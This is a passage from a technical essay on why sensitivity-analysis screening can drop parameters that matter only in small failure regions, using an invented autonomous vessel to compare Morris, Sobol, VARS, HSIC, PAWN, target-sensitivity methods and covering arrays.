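Dropping the group is justified if its total index is exactly zero. By the theorem, the average wrongly mapped volume is then zero. Since a volume cannot be negative, a fixed value chosen at random has zero wrongly mapped volume with probability one, and so preserves every failure region that has any volume.

The tester can also drop any number of independent parameters together if each has an index of zero, since the group's total index is at most the sum of theirs. An index of zero stays zero under any other distribution that has a density over the same ranges. Neither holds for an index that is low but not zero. The ferry lane, for example, raised the index of sun bearing from 0.037 to 0.16.

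The exception for values with probability zero can matter in practice because default settings are often special. Suppose the simulator switches off its weather model, including the fog that causes the failures in region A, when rain intensity is exactly 0, and that changing the intensity among positive values has no effect on the outcome. Random draws almost never produce exactly 0, so rain has a total index of zero. But a tester who fixes rain at 0 removes every failure in region A. Even a parameter with an index of zero is therefore safer to fix at a random value.

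All of this applies to the true index. An estimate of zero only means that changing the parameter made no difference in the runs so far, which can easily happen if the parameter matters only in a small region. To show that the true index is zero, the tester needs evidence other than sampling, such as proof that the simulator never uses the parameter.

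## How a small failure region escapes the screening

Sun bearing (x9) has a true total index of 0.037 for the vessel's failure indicator, so a tester who knew that value and used a cutoff of 0.01 would keep the parameter. But the tester only has estimates from a limited number of runs, and these can easily be zero. If the tester screens on the margin instead, even the true index can fall below the cutoff. The vessel's figures are calculated from its two invented failure regions, not measured on a real simulator.

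### A grid that misses the band

A Morris design with four levels sets x9 to 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, but the sun dazzles the camera only when x9 is between 0.1 and 0.2. No run can land in region B, so every elementary effect of x9 on the failure indicator is exactly zero. More trajectories don't help, because they all use the same four levels. Crossing angle (x3) also scores zero, even though one of its levels lies within region B's range for x3, because it matters only when x9 is in range too.

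Adding levels doesn't reliably solve the problem, because the grid needs a level inside the band of all three parameters at once.

| Levels | Closing speed (0.3 to 0.5) | Crossing angle (0.6 to 0.7) | Sun bearing (0.1 to 0.2) | Can a run land in region B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/3 | 2/3 | None | No |
| 6 | 2/5 | 3/5, on the edge | 1/5, on the edge | Only if the edges belong to the region |
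| 8 | 3/7 | None | 1/7 | No |
| 10 | 3/9 and 4/9 | 6/9 | 1/9 | Yes |

With eight levels, the grid has a value inside the sun bearing band but no longer has one inside the crossing angle band, so both parameters still score zero. With ten levels and the usual step of 5/9, x9 has an effect in 0.4 per cent of trajectories, so the tester needs 748 trajectories, or 9,724 runs, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing that effect at least once. A tester who doesn't know where the region is can't know that ten levels are better than eight.

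According to Kucherenko and Iooss, one of the two main drawbacks of the Morris method is that it can't correctly account for effects much narrower than its step. This is because the step is comparable in size to the parameter's whole range and the points come from a fixed grid.

### The chance of seeing an effect

The tester can avoid the grid by starting from random points and redrawing one parameter at a time. Redrawing x9 changes the outcome only if two conditions hold. Closing speed and crossing angle must both lie in their bands for region B, which has probability 0.02, and x9 must move into or out of its own band, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Each redraw of x9 therefore has a 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.0036 chance of changing the outcome. With 20 effects, the tester has a 7 per cent chance of seeing at least one change. With the 30 effects that Henze and colleagues recommend, the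 chance is 10 per cent.

| Parameter | Chance that one redraw changes the outcome | Effects for a 95% chance of seeing a change | Runs in a 12-parameter design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing speed (x1) | 0.083 | 35 | 455 |
| Visibility (x2) | 0.075 | 39 | 507 |
| Crossing angle (x3) | 0.0036 | 831 | 10,803 |
| Sun bearing (x9) | 0.0036 | 831 | 10,803 |

Screening works well for closing speed and visibility because they affect the outcome across a large part of the parameter space. About 500 runs will probably reveal both effects. But there is an 80 per cent chance that the same runs will show no effect from either crossing angle or sun bearing. The tester would then see two influential parameters and ten that appear to have no effect.

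The calculation works for any box-shaped failure region. Let v be the region's volume and w the share of the dropped parameter's range that it spans. The other conditions for failure hold with probability v/w, and a redraw moves the parameter into or out of the region's range with probability 2w(1 − w). Multiplying the two gives the chance that one redraw changes the outcome:

2v(1 − w)

This is never more than twice the region's volume. A parameter that matters only inside a small region is therefore about as hard to detect as the region itself, and the tester also has to pay for all the other parameters in the design. Plain random sampling has a 95 per cent chance of hitting region B within 1,497 runs, about a seventh of what the screening needs to detect x9. For small regions, the ratio between the two is roughly

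(d + 1) / [2(1 − w)]

where d is the number of parameters. With 40 parameters instead of 12, the screening would need about 23 times as many runs as random sampling.

An effect can be harder to detect but less dangerous to miss. For the earlier region that spans 95 per cent of a dropped parameter's range, redrawing the parameter changes the outcome only once in 5,000 attempts, but fixing it at a random value seldom makes the search miss the region. Redrawing sun bearing changes the outcome more often, once in 278 attempts, but fixing it at a random value usually makes the search miss region B.

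Hitting region B by luck during the screening also takes longer than with random sampling, because the runs from one starting point are nearly identical. If the tester returns to the starting point after each redraw, the 13 runs have a 0.72 per cent chance of including at least one failure in region B. A 95 per cent chance takes 415 starting points, or 5,395 runs.

### Too few informative pairs

A Sobol analysis detects x9 more often, mainly because it uses more runs. With 12 inputs, it takes about a hundred times as much computation as a basic Morris analysis, according to *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012). In the vessel's analysis with N = 1,000 (14,000 runs), an average of 3.6 pairs for x9 have different outcomes, and there is a 2.7 per cent chance that none do.

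The chance of losing region B is higher, because the search also needs crossing angle to find it. The probability that at least one of the two parameters shows no change is about 5 per cent. *SSRCA* (2025), which uses Sobol indices to study simulations of many interacting agents, notes that analysts commonly choose a power of 2 for N. With N = 512, the analysis takes 7,168 runs, and the chance of seeing no change from x9 rises to 16 per cent.

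Even when x9 shows an effect, its estimated index is very coarse, because each pair with different outcomes adds about 0.01. A tester with a cutoff of 0.02 would drop x9 about 13 per cent of the time, although its true index is almost twice the cutoff.

### Dilution in the margin

A short calculation shows how strongly harmless variation in the margin can hide a rare failure. Suppose the margin has a standard deviation of 1 over all scenarios and falls by 2 inside region B, and that sun bearing has no other effect. Its total index for the margin is then

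0.02 × 2² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0072

The index for x9 is the share of scenarios in which x9 matters, multiplied by the variance it causes there. The total variance is 1, so dividing by it changes nothing. The result, 0.0072, is about a fifth of the index for the failure indicator and falls below even the conservative cutoff of 0.01. More runs would not correct this, because 0.0072 is the true value.

In general, if the margin has a standard deviation of σ and falls by c inside the region, the index is

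c² · v(1 − w) / σ²

If the margin has a standard deviation of 100 metres, the dazzled camera would have to reduce the vessel's clearance by 236 metres for the index of x9 to reach a cutoff of 0.01. Widening the range of another parameter can lower the index further. If this doubles the variance of the margin, the index halves to 0.0036.

Raguet and Marrel (2018), in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, distinguish a parameter's influence on the output as a whole from its influence on whether the output enters a critical range, such as failure. Screening for the second kind of influence avoids the dilution. However, they note that every method of this type has difficulty when the probability of reaching the critical range is low. The vessel's 3.6 informative pairs are an example of this difficulty.

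### Dependence on scale

Hydrologists Razavi and Gupta (2015) make a related criticism of averaged scores in *What do we mean by sensitivity analysis?* They argue that sensitivity is clearly defined only at a single point, as the slope of the output, and has no unique definition over a whole parameter space. Different methods measure different properties of the output and can reach conflicting conclusions about the same parameter.

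Puy, Lo Piano and Saltelli (2020), in *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?*, summarise two of Razavi and Gupta's objections. A Morris score depends heavily on the step the analyst chooses, and a Sobol' index doesn't account for how the output is arranged in space. In one of Razavi and Gupta's examples, a function with one hump and a function with several have the same variance and equal Sobol' indices, although the second changes much more over short distances.

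Razavi and Gupta's alternative is the Variogram Analysis of Response Surfaces (VARS). For each parameter, it measures how much the output changes over a distance h:

γ(h) = ½ · E[(f(x with x_i + h) − f(x))²]

*sensobol* (2021), a paper on a software package for sensitivity analysis, explains that this separates a parameter's influence by scale. Razavi and Gupta recommend adding up γ over distances of up to 10, 30 and 50 per cent of the parameter's range. According to *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025), Razavi and Gupta also connect the measure to the variance of Morris's elementary effects and to the Sobol total index.

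For region B, the choice of scale makes little difference as long as the tester avoids very small steps. A step of 0.01 in x9 changes the outcome in 0.04 per cent of attempts, a step of 0.1 in 0.44 per cent, and a step of 0.5 in 0.40 per cent. Even a step as wide as the band is only slightly better than a random redraw, which changes the outcome in 0.36 per cent, because closing speed and crossing angle must also be in their bands, whatever the step in x9.

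VARS also samples differently, running a line of evenly spaced points along every parameter from each random centre. With a spacing of 0.1, the line for x9 always includes a point in its band, so any centre with the right closing speed and crossing angle reveals the effect. This raises the chance per centre to 2 per cent, but each centre takes 109 runs for 12 parameters. A 95 per cent chance takes 149 centres, or 16,241 runs, which is more runs than the random redraws needed. Puy and colleagues found that most published studies used between 20 and 50 centres, which would give a 33 to 64 per cent chance.

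Puy and colleagues also defend Sobol indices on principle. They argue that a score needs a clear definition of importance, and that appeals to intuition don't provide one. If the aim is to know how much learning a parameter's value would reduce uncertainty, two functions with the same variance should get the same score. They consider the total index the right measure for finding parameters that the analyst can fix at any value without affecting the output's variance. They object that VARS gives the analyst several scores and no rule for choosing between them. Of the 12 independent VARS applications whose scores they could identify, nine used only one score.

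They also dispute the claim that VARS needs 20 to 100 times fewer runs. Across 4,096 randomly varied comparisons, the median correlation between the estimated and true total indices was 0.99 for Jansen's estimator and 0.97 for the version of VARS that estimates the same index. They conclude that VARS is a useful addition for studying the shape of a model's output but does not replace the older indices.

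This is a good defence of Sobol indices as a measure of variance, but the tester needs to know whether any value of x9 can cause a failure that the remaining parameters would not reveal. Neither a total index nor a variogram shows this, because both are averages over the parameter space and region B fills only 0.2 per cent of it.

Several of the opponents, including Gupta, Saltelli, Puy and Lo Piano, later collaborated on *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis* (Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues), which lists finding uninfluential factors to fix or remove as one of the main purposes of sensitivity analysis. The practice is also current in engineering. *Reduced-Space Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization of Process Simulation Models* (2026) states that variables with a negligible total index "can be safely fixed at nominal values". That may be reasonable when optimising a process, where a small loss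 of accuracy often does little harm, but a tester who uses the method should not assume it is safe.

### How much warning failures give

Region B has sharp edges, so results outside it give no sign that a failure is near. Real failures may be easier to detect. If a vessel's camera fails completely at one sun bearing, it probably works slightly less well at neighbouring bearings, so the vessel's margin would start to fall before it reaches the failure region.

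Suppose this warning zone is three times as wide as region B in each of the three parameters that define it. Its volume is then 27 times as large, or 0.054, and it spans 0.3 of the range of x9. By the formula above, a redraw of x9 crosses its edge with probability 2 × 0.054 × 0.7 = 0.076. The chance that twenty effects reveal x9 rises from 7 to 79 per cent. Even on the four-level grid the chance is 72 per cent, because the grid's lowest level lies in the warning zone. If the margin is one standard deviation lower throughout the zone and two lower in region B, the total index of x9 rises from 0.007 to 0.042, above a cutoff of 0.01.

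Much testing of autonomous systems depends on such warnings. Falsification is the search for a run that breaks a formal requirement. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) reports that the most prominent approach minimises a score of how close each run came to breaking the requirement. This score is a margin, and the paper adds that it requires knowledge of the system and can be difficult to compute. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that search-based and learning-based methods are approximate and cannot guarantee finding the most critical scenarios.

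*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether near misses lead to failures. It starts with simulated drives that two automated driving systems, InterFuser and Transfuser, completed without a collision. A tool called Foresee uses the vehicles' positions, speeds and directions to find moments when a collision was close. It then reruns a few seconds around each moment with another vehicle model or a different steering angle for the nearest vehicle.

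With ten-second clips and up to four moments per drive, Foresee found an average of 94 collisions for InterFuser, compared with 33 for randomly chosen moments. For Transfuser, the averages were 28 and 21, a difference the paper describes as a very small effect. Using near misses to choose the moments therefore helped find collisions for InterFuser but was hardly better than chance for Transfuser.

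Naziri and colleagues also ran an exhaustive search on InterFuser, rerunning a clip around almost every second of every drive. It found 233 collisions, and Foresee had found about 40 per cent as many. The exhaustive search made far more attempts and its clips overlapped, so the gap does not show that the remaining collisions came without warning. But Foresee's forecasts use only vehicle movements, so they would give no warning of glare that is about to blind a camera.

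Other recent evidence suggests that small regions with distinct behaviour are common. Wehbe and Bak (2025), in *Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators*, searched for rare behaviours without using a margin. In one benchmark, an object moves across a grid of cells, and each order of visiting the cells counts as a separate behaviour. They assume that points between runs with the same behaviour will also behave the same, so they search elsewhere. On one version of the benchmark, their method found an average of over 136 behaviours in 5,000 runs, while random sampling found fewer than half as many in 100,000.

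That case was favourable, as the average speed-up over all 16 versions was about sixfold. Many of the rare behaviours may be harmless. The result still matters for screening because a parameter that triggers a behaviour in only a tiny part of the space will rarely show an effect in a few dozen redraws.

*Where World Models Break* (2026) tested world models, learned models that predict what happens next in an environment. In one deterministic case, changing only the starting position from one valid value to another raised the average error in the predicted position from 13 to 89 pixels. A single input can therefore make a large difference, although two starting positions aren't enough to tell whether the error rises gradually between them. *WM-Cov* (2026) states that driving failures often arise from interactions between the context and the behaviour of road users, so its measure of test coverage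 counts pairs of conditions as well as single ones. Averaged sensitivity scores are least reliable for these failures, because each extra condition shrinks the share of scenarios in which a parameter matters.

The clearest evidence of failures without warning comes from ordinary software. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) found that the scores that guide automatic searches for test cases are mostly flat when the search tests a whole program. One cause is true-or-false conditions, which give the same score for every input until one switches them. An autonomous vessel's software also has such conditions, for example a rule that discards camera images above a certain brightness. The margin could stay the same up to that threshold and then drop suddenly.

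How well a test plan works can depend on something the tester doesn't know in advance. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) shows this for automated cars by comparing ordinary driving with a plan that gives every type of scenario the same number of tests. When only one type is prone to failure, the equal plan does better if that type is rare on the road, because it tests that type more often, and ordinary driving does better if it is common. With screening, a tester who expects performance to degrade gradually, as it often does when fog thickens, has some reason to trust a low sensitivity score for the margin, but that score is much weaker evidence if the software can switch abruptly between modes.

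## Screening for failures and for combinations

Averaging over all scenarios dilutes the effect of sun bearing (x9). A tester can reduce this problem by studying the failing runs separately, but only once the search has produced some failures of the right kind. The tester may therefore also want a covering array, a test plan that includes every combination of settings for any small group of parameters.

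### Target and conditional sensitivity

Raguet and Marrel define target sensitivity as a parameter's influence on whether the output enters a critical range, such as failure, and conditional sensitivity as its influence on the output within that range. For the vessel, the first is the parameter's influence on whether it fails, and the second is its influence on how badly.

*Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent and reliability-oriented sensitivity measures* (Derennes, Morio and Simatos, 2019) gives a toy model in which target and conditional sensitivity rank the inputs in opposite order. The system fails when its output exceeds 3. The output is X1 when X1 is at most 3, and X1 + |X2| when X1 is higher, so X1 alone decides whether the system fails and X2 only makes a failure worse. On a scale from 0 to 1, the target sensitivity is 0.999 for X1 and 0 for X2, while the conditional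 sensitivity is 0.08 for X1 and 0.77 for X2. A tester could therefore drop X2 if the goal is only to find failures, but not if the goal is to find the worst failure.

Raguet and Marrel found a similar reversal when the output is the smaller of two inputs, one standard normal and one uniform between 0 and 1. They treated the highest tenth of outputs, those above 0.62, as critical. The normal input has more influence on the output overall, because it often falls far below zero. It also has more influence on whether the output is critical, though by a smaller margin. Within the critical range, the uniform input has more influence on the output, because it can't exceed 1 and so is usually the smaller of the two.

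When failures are rare, a yes-or-no output wastes most of the runs. Raguet and Marrel suggest giving near misses partial weight:

w = exp(−m / (s·σ))

where m is the distance from the critical range, σ the standard deviation of the output and s a constant, which they set to 1/5. If the vessel's margin has a standard deviation of 100 metres, a run with 20 metres to spare counts as 0.37 of a failure, and one with 100 metres to spare as 0.007. In their experiments the weights made most estimates more consistent from one sample to the next. But in one case the weighted target scores simply reproduced the scores for the whole output. The weights also can't help with a failure like region B, which gives no warning in neighbouring scenarios.

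### Comparing failing runs with all runs

The simplest target measure compares the distribution of a parameter's values in failing runs with its overall distribution. If the parameter has no influence, the two distributions are the same. According to Raguet and Marrel, this comparison goes back at least to 1980, when Spear and Hornberger introduced it for environmental models under the name regional sensitivity analysis. They measured the largest gap between the parameter's cumulative distributions in failing and non-failing runs.

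Derennes and colleagues instead compare the failing runs with the original distribution:

1. Simulate random scenarios and set the failing runs aside.
2. For each parameter, estimate the density of its values among the failing runs.
3. Subtract the parameter's original density at every value.
4. Add up the absolute differences over the whole range and halve the result.

As a formula, with F standing for failure,

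η_i = ½ ∫ |f(x_i | F) − f(x_i)| dx_i

A score of 0 means that the distributions are identical, and a score of 1 means that they do not overlap. All parameters can share the same runs, so screening more parameters does not require more runs.

For the surface vessel, the scores can be calculated from the two known failure regions. Region A contains 96.2 per cent of all failures, and x9 can have any value there. Region B contains the other 3.8 per cent, where x9 is always between 0.1 and 0.2. As a result, 13.5 per cent of failures have x9 in that band, compared with 10 per cent of all scenarios. The difference, 0.035, is the score for x9.

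| Parameter | All failures | Failures in region A only | Failures in region B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing speed (x1) | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Visibility (x2) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Crossing angle (x3) | 0.035 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Sun bearing (x9) | 0.035 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Each of the other eight | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pooling all the failures therefore does not help much. In 1,000 random runs the vessel fails about 52 times. On average, seven of those failures have x9 in the band, compared with five if x9 had no influence. The tester would need roughly 12,000 runs for an 80 per cent chance of noticing the difference, even if they knew which band to check.

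Separating the failures by region works much better. In 2,000 random runs, about 100 failures land in region A and four in region B. A plot of the failures against closing speed shows one large group above 0.8 and a few runs between 0.3 and 0.5. The tester can then examine the small group alone. In that group, all four values of x9 lie within one tenth of its range. The probability that a given irrelevant parameter would do the same is

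4 × 0.1³ − 3 × 0.1⁴ = 0.0037

With eight irrelevant parameters, the chance that at least one does so is about 3 per cent. Four failures are therefore enough to strongly suspect that x9 and x3 are relevant, whereas the redrawing design needed 10,803 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing any effect of x9.

Comparing one parameter at a time can miss an interaction completely. In the earlier example, the vessel drifts into danger when wind and current push it the same way. Half of the failures have wind from port and half from starboard, as in the scenarios overall. The same is true of current, so both parameters score 0 although together they determine every outcome. The tester can detect this interaction by comparing pairs of parameters. Wind and current always push the same way in the failures, which gives the pair a score of 0.5. With 12 parameters there are 66 pairs, and the tester can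 check them without new runs.

### Sensitivity indices from failing runs

The distribution of failures also gives the Sobol indices of the failure indicator. As *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* explains, Bayes' rule converts the density of a parameter among the failures into the probability of failure at each of its values:

P(F | x_i) = P(F) · f(x_i | F) / f(x_i)

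The first-order index then follows from the variance of this probability. For x9, the density ratio is 1.346 inside the band and 0.962 outside it, which gives the same index as the direct calculation. The paper extends the method to dependent parameters by giving each parameter one index that includes its dependence on the others and one that excludes it.

*Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* also uses existing runs. The tester changes the assumed distribution of one parameter, for example by shifting its mean, and weights each failing run by the new density divided by the old one. The change in the estimated failure probability measures the parameter's influence. The method assumes that extreme values cause the failures, which is false for sun bearing. Shifting the mean of x9 from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the vessel's failure probability by only about 2 per cent.

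Shapley effects take interactions into account and divide them among the parameters involved. They come from a rule in game theory for sharing the winnings of a team. Suppose that the tester learns the parameter values one by one. Each new value explains some additional variance, and the amount depends on what the tester already knows. The Shapley effect is a parameter's average contribution over all possible orders:

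Sh_i = (1/d!) Σ [S(parameters before i, and i) − S(parameters before i)]

Here S is the share of variance that a group explains. In the example of fog and heavy traffic, fog contributes 1/3 if the tester learns it first and 2/3 if the tester learns it second, so its Shapley effect is 1/2. Shapley effects always add up to 1. The wind and current also have Shapley effects of 1/2 each, although both first-order indices are zero. Sun bearing has a Shapley effect of 0.014, between its first-order index of 0.0007 and its total index of 0.037.

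Twelve parameters have 479 million possible orders, so the tester can only sample these orders. In *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) present a method that estimates Shapley effects from a single set of failing runs. They designed it for more than ten parameters because earlier methods mostly handle fewer. It also bounds the estimation error without new simulations. The difficult part is estimating how the failures are distributed across many parameters at once.

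When parameters are dependent, Shapley effects can give a positive score to a parameter that doesn't affect the system, as Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge. The tester then keeps that parameter unnecessarily, which is safer in a failure search than dropping one that matters.

### Kernel measures and the ICSCREAM procedure

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures whether runs with similar values of a parameter also tend to have similar outcomes. For each pair of runs, the tester computes the similarity of the two parameter values, commonly as

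k(z, z′) = exp(−(z − z′)² / 2σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the parameter, and does the same for the two outputs. After subtracting row and column averages from both tables of similarities, the tester multiplies matching entries and takes the mean. With this kernel, the true HSIC is zero only if the parameter and the output are independent.

An HSIC estimate from a limited sample is rarely exactly zero, so the tester needs to know how large it could be by chance. One way to find out is to shuffle the outputs among the runs many times and recompute HSIC after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a score at least as high as the original.

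HSIC can detect some parameters with a first-order index of zero. In one test function used by Raguet and Marrel, the third input changes the spread of the output but not its average. Its HSIC score was clearly positive with 1,000 runs. However, the second input seemed uninfluential according to HSIC, although it explains 29 per cent of the variance.

HSIC loses this advantage when the output is a failure indicator. For a yes-or-no output, the probability of failure also determines the spread, so HSIC is zero exactly when the first-order index is zero. It would miss both wind and current, and it could easily miss sun bearing, whose first-order index is tiny.

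Marrel, Iooss and Chabridon (2020), in *The ICSCREAM methodology*, combine HSIC screening with a map of the critical region. They studied simulated accidents in which a nuclear reactor loses coolant through a broken pipe. The output was the highest temperature of the metal around the fuel, and they counted the hottest tenth of runs as critical. Some inputs were scenario parameters, such as the size of the break, whose dangerous values they wanted to find. The rest were uncertain physical quantities.

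| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain inputs | 96 | 97 |
| Scenario parameters to map | 2 | 10 |
| Simulations | 889 | 1,000 |
| Critical temperature | 673 °C | 672 °C |

The engineers first run a random sample. They then test each input's influence on the temperature and on whether the temperature is critical, and combine the two results into one p-value. Inputs with a p-value below 0.05 are primary, and those between 0.05 and 0.10 are secondary. Next they fit a Gaussian-process surrogate and use hundreds of thousands of its predictions to estimate the probability of a critical temperature at each value of the scenario parameters.

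In both cases, the tests selected a little over 20 primary inputs and a few secondary ones. In the first case, the target tests identified two additional inputs as very influential, including the reactor's residual power. Screening on temperature alone would have ranked both lower.

Three choices make this procedure safer than a simple cutoff. First, Marrel and colleagues keep every scenario parameter in the surrogate, whatever its p-value. In the second case, they kept all ten even though the tests found no influence for eight of them. They also keep the secondary inputs, in a simplified form that limits the extra work. Finally, they vary the remaining inputs at random in the simulations and treat their effect as noise in the surrogate, so no input is fixed at a harmless value.

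The surrogates explained about 80 per cent of the variation in temperature. Adding the discarded inputs did not improve the predictions, so Marrel and colleagues suspect that irregular behaviour in the simulator accounts for part of the remaining variation. This result is reassuring about the average prediction, but it would not reveal a discarded input that matters in only a few scenarios.

They also observed secondary inputs becoming primary as the sample grew, so a p-value above 0.05 means only that the test did not detect an influence in that sample. Their definition of critical covers a tenth of the runs, which helps by giving the tests about 90 to 100 examples. For the vessel, 1,000 runs would include about two failures in region B, far too few for such tests.

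### The PAWN method and emergency braking

PAWN compares whole distributions of the output. The tester divides a parameter's range into slices and compares the cumulative distribution of the output within each slice to that of all runs. The largest vertical gap between the two curves is the score for that slice. The parameter's index is the median or maximum score over all slices.

In *Assessing safety functionalities in the design and validation of driving automation* (2023), Coppola, D'Aniello and colleagues applied PAWN to a simulated emergency braking system. A cyclist emerges from behind an obstacle and crosses the path of a car, a scenario used in the official tests of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. The researchers varied seven parameters: the speeds of the car and the bicycle, the length and width of the bicycle, two coordinates of the obstacle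 and the slope of the road. They spread 4,000 runs evenly over the parameter space and divided each parameter's range into 20 slices. The output was the distance between the stopped car and the expected point of impact, negative if the car stopped too late.

Bicycle speed had the highest median index, 0.365, followed by car speed at 0.320 and road slope at 0.113. The other four parameters scored below a dummy parameter that the simulation ignored. When Coppola and colleagues restricted the comparison to negative distances, car speed ranked first. The same three parameters still scored above the dummy, so in this case focusing on failures changed the ranking but not which parameters to drop.

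The official test conditions fix bicycle speed, the parameter that turned out to have the most influence, at 15 km/h. Coppola and colleagues simulated 54 combinations based on those conditions, using nine car speeds, two obstacle positions and three slopes. The car failed in ten of them, with a worst overrun of 2.71 metres. In the 4,000 varied runs it failed 1,213 times, with a worst overrun of 6.84 metres. The failure rates are not directly comparable, because the varied runs included bicycle speeds up to 40 km/h and steeper slopes. Still, testing only at 15 km/h missed all the failures caused mainly by a fast bicycle.

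The scores also depended on sample size. With about 500 runs, road slope scored no higher than the parameters with no apparent influence, and its score rose above theirs only as the sample grew. A tester limited to so few runs could easily have dropped it.

The choice between the median and the maximum also affects the result. Sun bearing can noticeably change the vessel's failure rate in only two of 20 slices, so the median does not reflect the effect. The maximum does, but an affected slice of 200 runs would have about 14 failures instead of the usual ten, a difference that could easily occur by chance.

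### Failures that the search has not found

If a search has sampled only region A, x9 looks uniform among the failures. Its target score is then zero apart from random variation, and sampling more failures from region A only reduces that variation. The conclusion that x9 has no influence on failure would hold for the sampled failures but not for the vessel as a whole.

Methods that produce failures efficiently can make this worse. Derennes and colleagues generate failing runs with sequential Monte Carlo, also called subset simulation. It starts with random scenarios and keeps those with the smallest margins. It then makes slightly changed copies of them and keeps the copies whose margins are below the current threshold. It lowers the threshold and repeats until the runs fail.

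This method finds rare failures with far fewer runs than random sampling if the margin falls gradually as scenarios get closer to those failures. In the vessel example, worsening visibility might gradually reduce the margin and lead the program into region A. The margin doesn't fall gradually toward region B, so the program could reach it only by chance. The tester might then have thousands of failing runs, with none from region B.

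A tester should record how the failing runs were obtained and include some random runs that ignore the margin. A covering array gives a stronger guarantee for failures that depend on a few parameters.

### Covering arrays

To build a covering array, the tester first gives each parameter a limited number of levels. An array has strength t if, for any t parameters, every combination of their levels occurs in at least one run. For example, an array of strength 2 covers every pair of levels from two different parameters. With v levels per parameter, the array needs at least v^t runs, because any t parameters have that many combinations of levels.

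| Strength | Minimum runs with 4 levels | With 10 levels | With 11 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 100 | 121 |
| 3 | 64 | 1,000 | 1,331 |
| 4 | 256 | 10,000 | 14,641 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 1,000,000 | 1,771,561 |

Region B depends on three parameters, so an array of strength 3 is enough if the levels are close together. With ten levels at 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on, the levels inside region B are 0.35 and 0.45 for closing speed, 0.65 for crossing angle and 0.15 for sun bearing. The array must contain both combinations of these levels, so at least two runs land in region B. The tester does not need to know where the region is or which three parameters define it.

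A real array can need more runs than the minimum. With 11 levels and 12 parameters, though, a simple formula reaches it exactly. Number the levels from 0 to 10, and let each run correspond to three whole numbers a, b and c in the same range. For the first 11 parameters, numbered j = 0 to 10, the level is the remainder of

a + b·j + c·j²

after division by 11. The level of the twelfth parameter is c. Because 11 is a prime number, the levels of any three parameters determine a, b and c uniquely. Every combination of three levels therefore occurs exactly once in the 1,331 runs. If the levels sit at the midpoints of 11 equal intervals, the array still has at least two runs in region B, as well as 66 in region A.

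For region B alone, the array gains little over random sampling, since 1,331 random runs have a 93 per cent chance of hitting the region. But the array also covers all the other three-parameter combinations in the same runs. Twelve parameters have 220 sets of three, and with ten levels per parameter, each set has 1,000 combinations. A tester would need about 15,300 random runs for a 95 per cent chance of covering all 220,000 combinations.

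Adding parameters to a covering array requires relatively few extra runs. A probability argument shows that an array of strength 3 with ten levels per parameter exists with at most about 12,300 runs for 12 parameters and about 16,100 for 40. More than tripling the number of parameters therefore raises this limit by less than a third. Tools that construct arrays often produce ones with fewer runs than the limit. A tester who uses a covering array thus has much less reason to drop parameters.

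The guarantee covers only combinations of the levels chosen for each parameter. Coppola and colleagues object that combinatorial testing treats parameters as discrete, whereas most real ones are continuous. With the four levels of the earlier Morris design, no array can reach region B, whatever its strength. If the sun dazzled the camera only in a band covering a fiftieth of the range, the tester would need 50 levels to be sure of reaching it. With 50 levels for every parameter, an array of strength 3 would need at least 50³, or 125,000, runs.

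The array's strength matters just as much. In the 121-run array of strength 2, exactly one run has both the crossing angle and the sun bearing needed for region B. That run lands in the region only if its closing speed is also right, which is true for about two of the 11 levels.

### Locating arrays

A covering array can produce a failure without showing what caused it. Suppose that the tester also varies daylight for the earlier vessel that fails when fog and heavy traffic coincide. Four runs cover every pair of settings:

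| Run | Fog | Heavy traffic | Dark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | Success |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Success |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Success |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Failure |

Run 4 contains three pairs: fog with traffic, fog with daylight, and traffic with daylight. None of them occurs in another run, so each explains the results equally well. The problem is larger in the 1,331-run array, where a failing run in region B contains 220 combinations of three levels that occur in no other run.

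A locating array is a covering array in which no two combinations occur in exactly the same set of runs. If a single combination causes all the failures, the list of failing runs identifies it. In the example, all eight possible runs form a locating array. The vessel fails in two of them, by day and by night in fog and heavy traffic, and fog with heavy traffic is the only pair that occurs in exactly those two runs. If there may be several causes, each possible set of causes must produce a different list of failing runs, which takes a larger array. Region A alone covers six pairs of levels in the 11-level array, so an array designed for a single cause would not be enough for this vessel.

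It often takes fewer runs to start from one failing run and redraw each parameter in turn. Redrawing sun bearing ends a failure in region B nine times in ten, but changes the outcome of a random scenario only once in 278 attempts. Redrawing each of the 12 parameters three times takes 36 runs and will usually reveal all three conditions. Finding the first failure takes more runs, and a covering array can provide it.

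### How many parameters a failure involves

The tester has to choose the strength before knowing what causes the failures. In search-based tests of two automatic emergency braking systems, critical scenarios became highly probable only when at least four parameters interacted. This result supports using strength 4 for comparable systems, but two systems are too few to establish a general rule. Strength 4 takes at least 256 runs with four levels per parameter and 14,641 with 11.

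Fault reports from ordinary software suggest that very high strengths are seldom necessary. In reports on medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database, most failures involved one or two factors, and none involved more than six. But these reports include only failures that somebody noticed and explained, and a failure that needs eight conditions is less likely to occur and harder to explain when it does.

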